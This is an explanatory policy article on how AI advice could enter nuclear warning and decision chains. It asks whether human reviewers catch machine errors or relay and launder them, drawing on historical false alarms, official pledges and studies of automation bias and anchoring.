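# Does a Human Decision-Maker Stop or Pass On the Influence of AI Advice in Nuclear Decisions?

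## How machine advice can reach a nuclear decision

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) consists of the people, procedures and equipment that a state uses to warn, direct and restrain its nuclear forces. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) repeats an estimate that the American version has about 250 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space. Only the president may authorise the use of US nuclear weapons, and everyone else in the system gathers information, gives advice or carries out the order.

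Artificial intelligence (AI) is beginning to gather some of the information used in nuclear decisions and may come to provide some of the advice. Nuclear-armed states have promised that humans will keep the decision, but that promise covers only who gives the order, not how much that person's judgment rests on what a machine supplied. If the machine is wrong, the people who handle its output before the order is given may catch the mistake or pass it on, perhaps giving it more weight than it had in the original output. Which happens depends on people at least as much as on software, and can partly be tested.

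### From sensor to order

Parts of the American path from warning to order are public, and a false alarm would have to pass through every stage to lead to an order. It would most likely start with the infrared satellites that detect the heat of a missile's motor shortly after launch. Ground radars then track the missile itself. Hart and Goldwater (1980), in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation’s Missile Attack Warning System*, a Senate inquiry into false alerts on two days in June 1980, expected radar to confirm a submarine-launched missile within minutes and a land-based one several minutes after that. The warning system uses both kinds of sensor because they rely on different physics, a practice known as dual phenomenology. Infrared alone can mislead because other things in the atmosphere and on the ground can look much like a missile motor.

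The data then go to a warning centre. Hayes (2026), in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16 “Missile Warning and NUDET Detection Operations”*, examines a 2011 document in which US Strategic Command (STRATCOM), which is responsible for nuclear operations, divided the work into detection, discrimination and notification. Detection means picking out a launch or a nuclear explosion from noise such as the aurora or solar glare. Discrimination means working out whether the event threatens the United States or its interests, and notification means sending the result to the command centres. STRATCOM acknowledged that operators can adjust how often the system gives anomalous reports but can never eliminate them, which is probably still true even if newer procedures have replaced the 2011 ones. It nonetheless asked throughout the document for "unambiguous" warning, an expectation that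 Hayes thinks is often misleading for real information.

The commander of NORAD, the joint US-Canadian aerospace command, judges whether North America is under attack. According to the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Advance Policy Questions for Vice Admiral Richard A. Correll, USN*, US Space Command has taken over the warning sensors, the system that fuses their data and the Missile Warning Center, while STRATCOM remains responsible for the integrity of the warning system as a whole.

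Warnings of shorter-range missiles in a region such as the Middle East follow looser rules. Flight times there are so short that commanders accept more false reports to get warnings sooner. In peacetime, an operator has to take two separate actions to release a warning message, to prevent accidental release, but in a crisis the site commander may cut that to one. The regional and strategic systems share satellites and ground stations, and Hayes worries that a regional error could spread into the central system within minutes.

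When the data suggest a threat or are ambiguous, officers at the command posts confer, and they dismiss most alarms. In 1980 there were three levels of formal conference. Duty officers held a missile display conference to look at odd data, more senior people such as the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff joined for a threat assessment conference, and a missile attack conference would have brought in the president. Hart and Goldwater counted 3,703 routine display conferences in the eighteen months to June 1980, and another 147 about detections that might have threatened North America. There were four threat assessment conferences in that period, and nobody had ever convened a missile attack conference. These figures are old, but the 2011 procedures also had separate event and threat conferences, so the system of levels seems to have survived in some form.

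If an alarm reached the president, he would join an emergency conference with the Secretary of Defense, the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs and other military leaders, who would describe the possible attack, assess it and explain the options. According to the Congressional Research Service, these advisers inform the president, but he does not need their agreement and they cannot overrule him. General Mark Milley, as Chairman, said he was in the "chain of communication" but not the chain of command. The president can choose from prepared war plans in a case that an aide carries near him or, if there is time, ask STRATCOM to draw up an alternative. He then proves his identity with codes and sends the order to the Pentagon and STRATCOM. Officers who doubt that an order is legal are more likely to consult and get it changed than to refuse it.

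At the end of the chain of command, Minuteman II crews heard an alarm, took down a coded message, verified it and unlocked a small red safe. The whole launch sequence took under five minutes, according to the National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *Launching Missiles*. A launch crew checks where the order came from, while people higher in the chain are responsible for judging whether the warning behind it was true.

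A missile from Russian territory would take about 30 minutes to reach the United States, and one from a nearby submarine might take half that. Detection, conferencing and transmission use up part of that time, and some analysts estimate that in the worst case the president would have less than ten minutes to listen and decide. Michael Hayden, a former CIA director, described the system as "not designed to debate the decision."

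But not every nuclear decision would look like this. A war in Europe might escalate over days. The president could wait out an attack and retaliate with the submarines that survived it, or could order first use with no missile in the air. Those decisions would depend less on radar tracks and much more on intelligence about what an adversary intends.

### Where AI could come in

Existing warning systems are semi-automated and leave interpretation to human operators. The Pentagon is currently concentrating on AI for planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work. *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (Scharre and Depp, 2026) describes AI in nuclear operations as a lower priority, though work continues in areas such as NC3 cybersecurity. The routes described below are therefore mostly possibilities, though products are already being developed for some of them.

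Machine advice can first enter the process at the sensors. Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, reports that in 2024 Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software for the US Space Force that would use an object's speed, shape and altitude to classify whether it was a missile, in order to reduce false tracks. Software could also compare the infrared signature of a suspected launch with those of known missiles, or look for unusual readings that suggest a broken sensor. This last use is attractive because technical failures have caused several nuclear false alarms.

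A later step is combining many sources into one picture. *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (Peck, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit asked companies for a tool to combine radar, satellite imagery, live video and classified intelligence reports into "confidence-scored alerts" about space and missile threats. The unit wants results on the screen within five seconds of the data arriving, and preferably within two. The request is for missile-defence software and doesn't mention presidents, but a scored alert is the kind of information that could reach a threat conference. Correll told the senators that he favoured bringing non-traditional sensors into the warning system, which would add to the data that people or software have to condense.

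AI could also help draw up the options. *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'* (Tucker, 2026) describes such a tool, but it is not evidence that AI is used in nuclear planning. AI's influence is hardest to block when it comes from outside NC3. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (2026) points to AI in intelligence analysis, cyber operations and targeting, all of which could affect how leaders interpret a warning or an adversary's intentions. For example, an analyst's AI-written summary can affect how the president understands a radar report two days later.

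An AI system is advisory if its output can change only what a person believes or considers, and it has control if its output triggers the next step without anyone's approval. Warnings, probabilities, summaries and ranked lists of targets are advisory because they inform a decision but cannot carry it out. Software that writes a briefing holds no launch codes, and a launch still requires the president to identify himself, officers to transmit the order and crews to verify it.

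The distinction between advice and automated action is harder to apply at lower levels. The Defense Innovation Unit wants its alerts to serve analysts and also to drive automated command-and-control workflows, so the same output could inform an analyst and trigger an automated step. Filtering is also hard to classify. A program that discards a track as debris doesn't launch anything, but officers can't overrule its judgment if they never see the track.

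People often call the safeguard a "human in the loop", meaning that a system cannot act until a person approves. But that person may have no basis for approving other than what the system provided. The Nuclear Threat Initiative doubts that anyone can yet say what would count as meaningful control when leaders depend on AI-generated assessments.

### Trusting a machine too much or too little

*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) defines automation bias as the tendency to rely too heavily on an automated system, in bad cases even against contradictory evidence. It distinguishes two kinds of resulting mistakes, errors of commission and errors of omission. It also discusses a case involving the US Navy's AEGIS weapons system in which the harm came from a bias against the automation, which researchers call algorithm aversion.

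| Term | Meaning | Nuclear example |
|---|---|---|
| Automation bias | Relying on an automated system more than its accuracy warrants | A duty officer believes a fused attack alert although working radars show nothing |
| Algorithm aversion | Rejecting an algorithm's advice even when it is right or more reliable than the alternative | A commander who remembers last month's false alarm waves away a correct warning |
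| Commission error | Acting on wrong machine advice | An adviser reports an attack to the president because software has mistaken a space launch for a missile |
| Omission error | Failing to act or notice because the machine raised no alert | A watch officer overlooks a real launch because a filter has marked it as debris |

A commission error does not prove automation bias, because someone who trusts a good system exactly as much as they should will still sometimes act on its mistakes. The right level of trust depends on how rare attacks are as well as on the system's accuracy. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one suspicious event in a million is a real attack, and that the software catches every attack but raises a false alarm on one harmless event in a thousand. It would be right 99.9 percent of the time, but there would be about a thousand false alarms for each real attack. An officer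 who took a single alarm as 99.9 percent certain would be far too confident, since the chance that it was real would be only about 1 in 1,000. Other evidence, such as a second sensor or a political crisis, can change these odds a lot, which is much of the reason for having people review the alarms.

### Transmission and added authority

Two differences between probabilities can describe whether people stop bad advice or pass it on. Below, P(act | X) is the probability that a person acts, given X.

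*Transmission* = P(act | the machine wrongly reports an attack) − P(act | same situation, no machine advice)

*Added authority* = P(act | a claim signed by a person) − P(act | the same claim labelled as machine output)

The first measure subtracts a baseline because some people would act without the AI's advice. Suppose 100 officers see an ambiguous radar picture and 10 recommend raising the alert. Another 100 see the same picture with a false AI warning, and 40 recommend it. Transmission is 0.40 minus 0.10, or 0.30. The 0.10 is due to the radar picture and the officers themselves. A further 100 officers see the same picture and receive the same warning under an intelligence officer's name, with no mention of AI. If 55 recommend raising the alert, added authority is 0.55 minus 0.40, or 0.15.

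A human step is a *firebreak* when transmission is near zero, so that wrong advice does not turn into action. It is a *relay* when transmission is high. *Laundering* occurs when transmission and added authority are both high. The advice gets through, loses its machine label and gains weight from whoever signed it. These measures and labels are this reference's own definitions, and other writers use some of the same words more loosely.

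When both measures concern the same false claim in the same situation, they add up to the total effect of the signed warning. In the example, that warning raised the share of officers who acted from 0.10 to 0.55, an increase of 0.45, of which 0.30 is transmission and 0.15 is added authority. A president might dismiss anything marked as AI output, with transmission near zero, and still act on the same claim from a trusted general. He would then stop the AI's influence only while the claim is labeled as AI output. Either measure can also be negative. Transmission is negative if an AI warning makes people less willing to act than no warning would, and added authority is negative if they trust the machine more than the colleague.

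Researchers have to define which action they are studying before they can measure whether machine advice influenced it. On 3 June 1980 a faulty chip made warning displays show missiles that did not exist. Hart and Goldwater recount that bomber crews ran to their aircraft and started the engines, while the command posts concluded within minutes that the data were wrong. The false report led crews to start their engines but did not lead anyone to launch weapons. Any experiment that reports a single figure has chosen one such action, and a figure for raising an alert cannot be used as a figure for ordering a strike.

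An officer who ignores every alert would score zero on transmission but would also ignore a warning of a real attack. Low transmission can therefore reflect either good judgment or algorithm aversion, and telling them apart requires knowing how the same officer responds when the software is right. Omission errors need a separate test, in which a real attack is under way and the software reports nothing.

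## The view that human judgment stops bad machine advice

Many officials and scholars expect people to stop a wrong machine warning before it reaches the president. In terms of the measures above, they expect transmission near zero for a launch order, even if a false alarm still sends bomber crews to their aircraft. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, Shanahan (2025), a general who once directed the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, describes a growing international consensus that AI must never replace human judgment in authorising or executing a launch. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* instead predicts that the use of nuclear weapons will always depend on human political decisions.

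Neither the rule nor the prediction shows whether the person deciding would notice a mistake. The argument that the person would notice is based on what people know and fear, and on procedures that make them look for a second source.

### Why a person might catch the mistake

Software that classifies a heat signature works only from the data it receives. An officer may also know that relations with Moscow are calm, that a training exercise is running down the hall, or that engineers installed a new computer last week. Depp and Scharre (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability*, argue that AI often lacks this kind of contextual understanding, but they think it could improve early warning if militaries combine its speed and precision with flexible human judgment. Peters (2026), in *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons*, thinks the risks of reducing human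 involvement in launch decisions probably outweigh the benefits, but he wants the Pentagon to use language models to understand how a conflict might escalate. Depp, Scharre and Peters all support using machine advice on the assumption that a person will judge it.

People also have to live with their decisions. Lin (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, argues that wisdom, compassion and mercy have a part in nuclear decisions, and that people who feel no horror at nuclear war probably should not make them. He expects computers to lack such traits for the foreseeable future but is unsure whether they always will.

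It is harder to show that responsibility makes people better at catching errors. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) discusses a survey of American ground controllers, the troops who direct air strikes. The controllers tended to prefer aircraft with a pilot on board to drones, and thought a pilot with "skin in the game" would perform better. The survey provided no evidence that this was so, and other military personnel dispute its findings.

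Fear of nuclear war can make organisations as well as individuals careful. Horowitz and colleagues expect it to produce a strong bias towards human control, though the safety record of nuclear operations makes them less confident that bureaucracies will manage automation well. They also expect states that fear losing their arsenal in a first strike to accept riskier automation. The Soviet Union reportedly built one such system, Perimeter, to guarantee retaliation if an attack killed its leaders. Depp and Scharre write that if Perimeter's sensors detected a nuclear attack and headquarters stayed silent, the system would pass launch authority to a relatively junior officer. Even in this system, a person seems to have had to take the last step, although that person might have known little beyond what the sensors had detected.

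The argument from procedure depends least on anyone's character. In the previous section's invented example, with one real attack per million suspicious events and one false alarm per thousand harmless ones, a single alarm meant only about a 1 in 1,000 chance of a real attack. If a second sensor of the same quality also raises an alarm, and its faults have nothing to do with the first one's, the chance rises to about 1 in 2:

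P(attack | both alarms) ≈ 0.000001 / (0.000001 + 0.001 × 0.001) = 0.5

If a second sensor would have detected any real attack but shows nothing, the alarm is false. An officer can therefore stop a bad warning by checking the second sensor, as the procedure requires, without any special insight. But multiplying the two sensors' false-alarm probabilities gives the chance that both are wrong only if they fail for unrelated reasons. If one computer garbles both feeds, the second alarm adds no evidence of an attack.

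Depp and Scharre concede that having people in the loop is not enough. They think it is unrealistic to expect someone who has passively watched a machine for hours to suddenly spot a failure and take over. The view that human judgment stops bad machine advice is most plausible for people who are already engaged in the work and have other information and the time to use it.

### What governments have promised

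Most official promises are narrower than this view. They commit a state to having a person make the decision, but few cover what that person hears beforehand.

The Biden administration's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, which Lin quotes, has the broadest wording. Its human-in-the-loop pledge covers "all actions critical to informing and executing decisions by the President" on starting or ending nuclear use. Advice is one way of informing a decision, so the pledge can cover it. France, Britain and the United States used much the same language in a joint paper for the 2022 review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In its own defence AI strategy of that year, Britain promises that "human political control of our nuclear weapons is maintained at all times", however it uses AI. That promise need not cover advice.

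Even the American wording is ambiguous. Depp and Scharre ask which actions count as critical to informing the president, and whether a person could satisfy the pledge just by delivering a recommendation that an algorithm had produced. Lin imagines an extreme case in which AI processes the satellite and radar data and gives the national leader a high-confidence recommendation, with no human in between. He thinks this would technically satisfy a promise to keep a human in the loop or in political control, although the leader would have nothing else to go on. His example fits the British promise better than the American one, which requires a human in the loop for actions critical to informing the president. It is hard to see who that human would be in Lin's example, unless the president counts. Lin prefers phrases such as "meaningful human control", which at least prompt people to ask what the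 human is supposed to do.

It is also unclear how much weight the 2022 pledge still carries. The Trump administration chose a "nuclear strategy review" over a new posture review, so the 2022 posture review remains the last formal one, according to Arms Control Association's *Anticipating the Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2026). Arms Control Association's *Pentagon Review to Assess Strategic Numbers* reports that Elbridge Colby, who leads the new review, told senators that the declaratory policy of Trump's first term was "very good". That policy predates the pledge. In June 2026 Trump ordered the Pentagon to adopt advanced AI faster while keeping it controllable, and to update its directive on autonomous weapons so that the use of AI respects the chain of command, according to Washington Examiner's *Trump says humans control the bomb. The code doesn’t know that yet* (2026). But much of the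 advice a president hears comes from people outside that chain, such as the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs.

Congress wrote a narrower principle into law in Section 1638 of the defence act for fiscal year 2025. Under that section, as quoted in Center for AI Policy's *FY 2025's NDAA Is a Valuable Yet Incomplete Accomplishment*, AI should not compromise the principle of "positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President". That principle does not include the word "informing". Encode, an advocacy group that helped develop the section, states in *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA* that it allows AI in early warning while humans keep the final authorisation. According to AGORA's *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, the section's title begins "Sense of Congress", a phrase that usually introduces an opinion rather than an enforceable duty.

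China made a similar promise in November 2024, when Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Peru. The White House statement, quoted in Sensi's *Biden and Xi agree humans, not AI, should decide*, affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The Chinese account that Lin quotes adds the words "instead of AI". Both versions cover the decision but not the advice behind it. According to The Star's *Biden, Xi agree they won’t give AI control over nuclear weapons* (2024), Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, said that neither country had seemed about to hand its weapons to AI and called human control over the decision a good place to start. In 2026, Scharre and Depp still defended human control and called the 2024 statement a "valuable first step". They conceded that nuclear-armed states had made only modest progress and that the Pentagon had used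 AI to support intelligence analysis and planning in Iran.

Donald Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, and the American account of their talks is broader but vaguer. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying they agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". SI stands for "super intelligence", the administration's preferred term for AI. Taken literally, "any military decisions" could include judging whether a warning is real, but Bessent then spoke of "major military actions" and of launching operations. He did not mention nuclear weapons in the remarks quoted.

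The Chinese account is even more general. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should ensure that AI "always remains under human control", with no reference to military decisions. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) points out that neither side has explained how the understanding will work.

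Only the American pledge and the 2022 joint paper clearly mention informing a decision, and AI is increasingly used for that purpose. The Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026) quotes STRATCOM's commander as saying in March that AI and machine learning "are now integral" to the command's mission, because they help it analyse and interpret large amounts of data. This is somewhat at odds with Scharre and Depp's judgment that nuclear AI is taking a back seat, though both could be right if STRATCOM mostly uses AI outside the warning and launch systems.

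### Three false alarms

Past false alarms support the case for human judgment better than official promises do. Warning systems have wrongly reported a nuclear attack several times, and each time people worked out that something was wrong.

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD and other American command posts showed a large Soviet missile attack. Somebody had inadvertently loaded a training tape into an operational computer. The tape simulated an attack, so officers had little reason to doubt it from the screens alone. They checked directly with the satellite and radar sites, which had detected no launches, and dismissed the alarm within minutes. By then, fighters and the president's emergency command plane had taken off, though the president was not aboard.

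Lin thinks that an AI system responsible for combining all the warning data would almost certainly have taken the tape for a real attack, because recognising the mistake required looking outside those data. That supports the view, but the officers caught the mistake by checking the data coming directly from the sensors, so intuition played a smaller part than it might seem. Software with its own connection to the sensors might also have detected the mismatch, and a person who could see only the combined picture would have been as poorly placed to catch the mistake as Lin's imagined AI.

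The displays were less consistent during the false alarm of 3 June 1980, which made the error easier to recognize. Displays at Strategic Air Command, which then ran the bombers and land-based missiles, showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States and, seconds later, many more. The screens cleared and then showed land-based missiles. Displays at the Pentagon's command post showed something different. When Strategic Air Command called NORAD, which received the sensor data, the officers there had no sign of an attack. The officers therefore had good grounds to call off the alert. A faulty chip in the equipment that passed messages from NORAD to the other command posts had inserted missile counts where there should have been zeros. The same fault caused another false alert three days later.

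On 26 September 1983, Soviet lieutenant colonel Stanislav Petrov was the watch officer for Oko, a satellite warning system, when it reported five American missile launches. Horowitz and colleagues describe a siren and a large red screen that flashed "launch" and "missile strike". Petrov later said that the system had reported the strike with its "highest" confidence. He put the odds that it was real at 50/50 and told his superiors that the system had malfunctioned. Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won’t solve AI warfare’s risks*, writes instead that Petrov decided not to alert his superiors. In both accounts, he did not pass the system's report up the chain of command as a warning of attack.

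Depp and Scharre give two reasons for Petrov's doubt. Five missiles were suspiciously few, since an American surprise attack would presumably involve hundreds, and the early-warning radars had not detected anything. The lack of radar detection would have been weak evidence at first, because a missile launched from the American interior flies for some minutes before a Soviet radar can detect it. So much of Petrov's early doubt probably came from his idea of what an attack should look like.

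At even odds, the choice also turned on which mistake would be worse. Let p be the chance that the attack is real. Calling it a malfunction is the better choice when

p × (harm of missing a real attack) < (1 − p) × (harm of reporting a false one)

At p = 0.5, the inequality depends only on which harm is greater. A false report might have started a nuclear war, while failing to report a real attack would have deprived Soviet leaders of some minutes of warning. Petrov need not have thought of it in these terms, but the inequality explains how someone can half believe a machine and still be right not to pass on its advice.

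### What survived alarms can prove

If somebody had launched on a false alarm, there might be nobody left to record the failure. Suppose people stop each serious false alarm with probability s. They stop all three with probability s³, which is 0.73 if s is 0.9 and 0.13 if s is 0.5, so three successes would ordinarily favour 0.9 over 0.5 by almost six to one. But if any failure would have killed everyone who could study it, historians would find three successes whichever figure was true and could learn nothing about s from them.

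Defenders can reply that the selection is not that strict. Even a large nuclear war in 1983 would probably have left survivors who knew about it, so its absence is real evidence. None of the many less famous alarms, including those behind the 147 conferences on possible threats that Hart and Goldwater counted, led to a conference with the president.

Three successes without a failure are consistent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level, with a failure rate as high as 63 percent per alarm. Adding the 147 conferences lowers that upper limit to about 2 percent, but many of them probably concerned events that never looked much like an attack, so they didn't test anyone's judgment very hard. Even at a 2 percent failure rate, the chance that people would let through at least one of 35 serious false alarms is about half.

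Some failures in conventional warfare do leave a record. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defence crews shot down two friendly aircraft, although humans had the final authority to fire in both cases. Horowitz and colleagues report that Army investigators found automation bias throughout the Patriot community, which had a culture of "trusting the system without question". Defenders can answer that a nuclear warning passes through several command posts and more than one kind of sensor, and that the Army has since trained Patriot operators to avoid this mistake. Both points are fair, but these safeguards depend more on training and procedure than on human judgment as such.

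Petrov's reasons for doubting the alarm were also specific to his case. If Oko had reported five hundred launches, he could not have reasoned that the attack was too small to be real, and the 1979 tape shows that a false alarm can be large. Software that merged satellite and radar data into one score might have hidden the lack of radar confirmation. We can't infer from his case that the next officer will find other reasons for doubt, though a defender might argue that there is always some context to draw on. The case more convincingly shows which conditions to preserve, above all a second sensor whose readings the officer can see separately.

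Another difficulty is that neither Petrov nor the American officers who dismissed the alarms of 1979 and 1980 could order a launch. Petrov was a warning officer, whose job was to tell the Soviet leadership whether an attack was under way. The best-known alarm to reach a head of state came in January 1995, when Russian warning crews took a Norwegian research rocket for a possible missile. President Boris Yeltsin did not order a launch, but one case is very little evidence of how leaders in general would respond.

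Defenders can reply that the leader's judgment matters less if several people check the warning first. If warning officers stop 90 percent of false alarms and senior officers stop 90 percent of the rest, only 1 in 100 false alarms reaches the president. This calculation assumes that the senior officers can catch what the warning officers missed. A general who hears only that the watch officer is confident cannot do that. Checks can also catch errors late, as in the 2026 case of a false AI-assisted intelligence report about a Chinese ship. Keating notes that American military planes were already in the air when somebody discovered the error.

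### When the crew overruled a correct machine

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) treats the shootdown as a case of algorithm aversion. In its account, the ship's Aegis combat system correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification in favour of their own wrong judgment. The paper also reports that West Point cadets were better calibrated towards algorithmic advice than the general public.

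The US Navy's investigation attributed a smaller role to the machine. Aegis recorded that the aircraft was climbing and transmitting a civilian code, but crew members reported that it was descending and had sent a military one. On that account, the system supplied correct data and the crew misidentified the aircraft. On either account, the crew fired although the ship had the correct information.

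This is a problem for the argument that human context is a safeguard, because context helped to mislead the crew. They were fighting Iranian gunboats and were ready to believe that an approaching aircraft was hostile. Petrov held back because he doubted his machine, whereas the Vincennes crew discounted what theirs showed and fired. A nuclear equivalent would be a president who hears that the sensors show no attack but strikes first because the crisis has convinced him that one is coming.

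The Aegis case is relevant even though Aegis was right and the defenders' claim is about bad advice. The same people have to handle both correct and incorrect advice, and a reviewer who rejects correct reassurance could start the war that the review is meant to prevent.

Their better answer is that the two settings differ. The captain of the Vincennes had a few minutes to decide and believed his own ship was in danger. A nuclear warning goes through more people, and a leader with missile submarines safely at sea can wait for more evidence without giving up the ability to retaliate. Requiring confirmation from two kinds of sensor would guard against human hunches as well as machine errors, but an American president could still order a launch without that confirmation.

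## The view that people pass machine advice on and lend it authority

The officers who dismissed the false alarms of 1979 and 1980 could contact a sensor site to check what it was tracking, but a president mostly hears other people's interpretations of the data. Critics of the promise to keep a human in the loop base their argument on this difference. They expect people to pass on wrong machine advice with its main claim intact, so that transmission is high, and some expect the advice to gain authority as it is passed on.

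Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, argue that current AI could help cause a nuclear war while people nominally remain in charge. In their view, leaders in a crisis may receive more information than they can digest, and ordinary human fallibility may then lead to war, even if the software never launches a weapon, recommends a strike or makes an error.

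### One warning on its way to a president

Suppose two nuclear-armed states are in a crisis. One of them sends a missile brigade's trucks out for an exercise every spring, and this year's exercise falls during the crisis. The other state's intelligence service watches the base with an AI system, which mistakes the exercise for launch preparations. The table shows how that mistake moves upwards, using invented wording and numbers.

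| Author | What the next person reads | Kind of step |
|---|---|---|
| AI system | "AI-generated. Fuel trucks at three shelters, consistent with launch preparation within 48 hours. Probability 60 percent, low confidence. No data on past exercises." | Machine output that no person has handled yet |
| Analyst | "AI tool reports launch preparation within 48 hours, low confidence. I would put it at 35 percent." | Relay |
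| Editor of the daily summary | "Signs of launch preparation within 48 hours." | Relay, and the machine label disappears |
| Head of intelligence | "We assess that the brigade may be preparing to launch within 48 hours." (signed) | Laundering, if the signature adds weight |

The system had 40 images of the base that week and put three on the analyst's screen. The other 37 showed crews washing vehicles. An analyst can dispute the images on the screen but has little reason to wonder about those left out. *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment* (Stein, 2026) describes a similar problem in civil nuclear safety reviews. Reviewers treat the lack of a prompt from the system as evidence, even if it results only from limits on what the system can detect or gaps in its training data.

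The phrase "consistent with launch preparation" then sets the question. The analyst asks whether a launch is coming, when a more open question would be why the trucks are out. The phrase is also weaker than it sounds. The odds of a launch against an exercise, once somebody has seen the trucks, are

P(launch | trucks) / P(exercise | trucks) = [P(launch) / P(exercise)] × [P(trucks | launch) / P(trucks | exercise)]

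If fuel trucks come out before every launch and also in every exercise, the last fraction is 1. Seeing the trucks is consistent with a launch, but it doesn't change the odds of a launch versus an exercise.

From the images alone the analyst would have said 10 percent, but the analyst read 60 percent first. People who start from someone else's number tend to move away from it too little, which psychologists call anchoring. A weighted average is a simple model of it:

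reported estimate = w × (number already seen) + (1 − w) × (own estimate)

With w at 0.5, the analyst reports 35 percent. A second analyst who would also have said 10 percent, but who reads the first analyst's 35, reports about 23. The error shrinks with each analyst, so human review does better than critics might expect, but only if each reader has a separate estimate to average in. An editor or general who has never looked at the images has no such estimate, so w is effectively 1. Stein thinks that reviewers who routinely see AI output before forming a judgment will gradually change how they review, in a way that is hard to detect from within.

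The caveats are lost next, even if nobody is dishonest. The daily summary has room for one line about the brigade, so its writer leaves out "low confidence" and "no data on past exercises". If three people shorten a text in turn and each keeps a caveat with probability 0.8, the caveat survives about half the time. Something similar happened without AI in 2002, when the US government published a short paper on Iraq's weapons based on a longer secret estimate. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence later found that the public version left out qualifiers and so misrepresented how sure the agencies were.

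Up to this point the staff have relayed the claim. The editor removed the machine label but added no authority. Laundering begins when the head of intelligence signs, if the president then gives the claim extra weight because it looks like the considered judgment of a whole service. Critics have reason to worry even if the signature adds no weight, because the president would still be reading a false claim with no sign that it came from a machine.

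The number of steps also weakens the critics' argument, because one analyst who remembers last spring's exercise can stop the claim at any of them. The critics' best reply is that people reading versions of the same text are not independent checks, since whatever persuaded the first reader, such as a plausible paragraph in a tense week, will probably persuade the others.

Staff might also use software to draw up the president's possible responses. Horowitz and colleagues warn that automation could reduce leaders' flexibility by narrowing their options, and an experiment described by Slovic and Lin suggests that a longer list can have its own effects. Nearly 3,000 American adults read about a winnable ground war with Iran that a nuclear strike on a city could end sooner, with no further American troop deaths. Of those told the strike would kill 100,000 civilians, 31.6 percent preferred it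 to continuing the ground war, compared with 27.6 percent of those told it would kill 2 million. Slovic and Lin call this near-indifference to a twentyfold difference in deaths "psychic numbing".

Later the participants saw both strikes side by side. Support for the larger one fell to 5.1 percent, but support for using either strike rose to 40 percent, because the larger strike made the smaller one look moderate. People with accurate casualty figures can therefore still be swayed by which options someone presents together. But the participants were members of the public who had already answered once, and no AI was involved, so the experiment can't show how a president would respond to a machine's list of options.

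### Who takes responsibility

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) offers one explanation for why an organisation might keep a bad chain of review even after it fails. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human operator takes the blame for an accident they had limited control over, which protects the reputation of the technology.

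One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded that there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. A presidential commission described systemic problems at the plant, but it also wrote that without "human failures" the accident would have been minor, and newspapers blamed human error.

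Her other main case is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and two junior pilots with little experience of flying by hand had to take over. They raised the nose when they should have lowered it. The stall warning added to the confusion because it stopped when the nose was so high that the computer treated the reading as invalid, and started again whenever a pilot began to correct the mistake. News reports focused on the pilots, although Airbus already knew that the sensors could ice up and had begun replacing them on other aircraft.

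A watch officer who passes on a false alert from a badly designed display could be blamed as these operators were, and the command might then replace the officer and keep the display. Elish doesn't think this always happens. When the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, the press blamed the software, partly because investigators had months to find the cause before the story became public. She also notes that automation has made flying much safer overall.

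Her idea concerns blame after an accident. It does not show that people who expect blame let more errors through, and they might even be more careful. Kahn and colleagues cite research in which people blamed harmful inaction less than equally harmful action, which should encourage a doubtful officer to wait. For an analyst, though, forwarding a report hardly feels like an action, while withholding it might.

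Responsibility can also move in the other direction, from a person to a machine. Rubel, Castro and Pham, in *Agency Laundering and Information Technologies*, compare this with mixing illegal cash into the takings of an honest business. In their example, a university department chair wants to abolish a subject without angering the people who teach it. The chair hands the decision to a committee whose members already want to abolish it, then tells the angry colleagues that the committee decided. Under their definition, a person launders their agency by meeting five conditions:

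1. The person is morally responsible for some matter.
2. The person ensures that another process, person or entity has a part in causing what happens.
3. The person presents that process as neutral, reliable or otherwise trustworthy.
4. The person thereby obscures how much they caused the outcome themselves.
5. As a result, the person fails to account properly for things they are responsible for.

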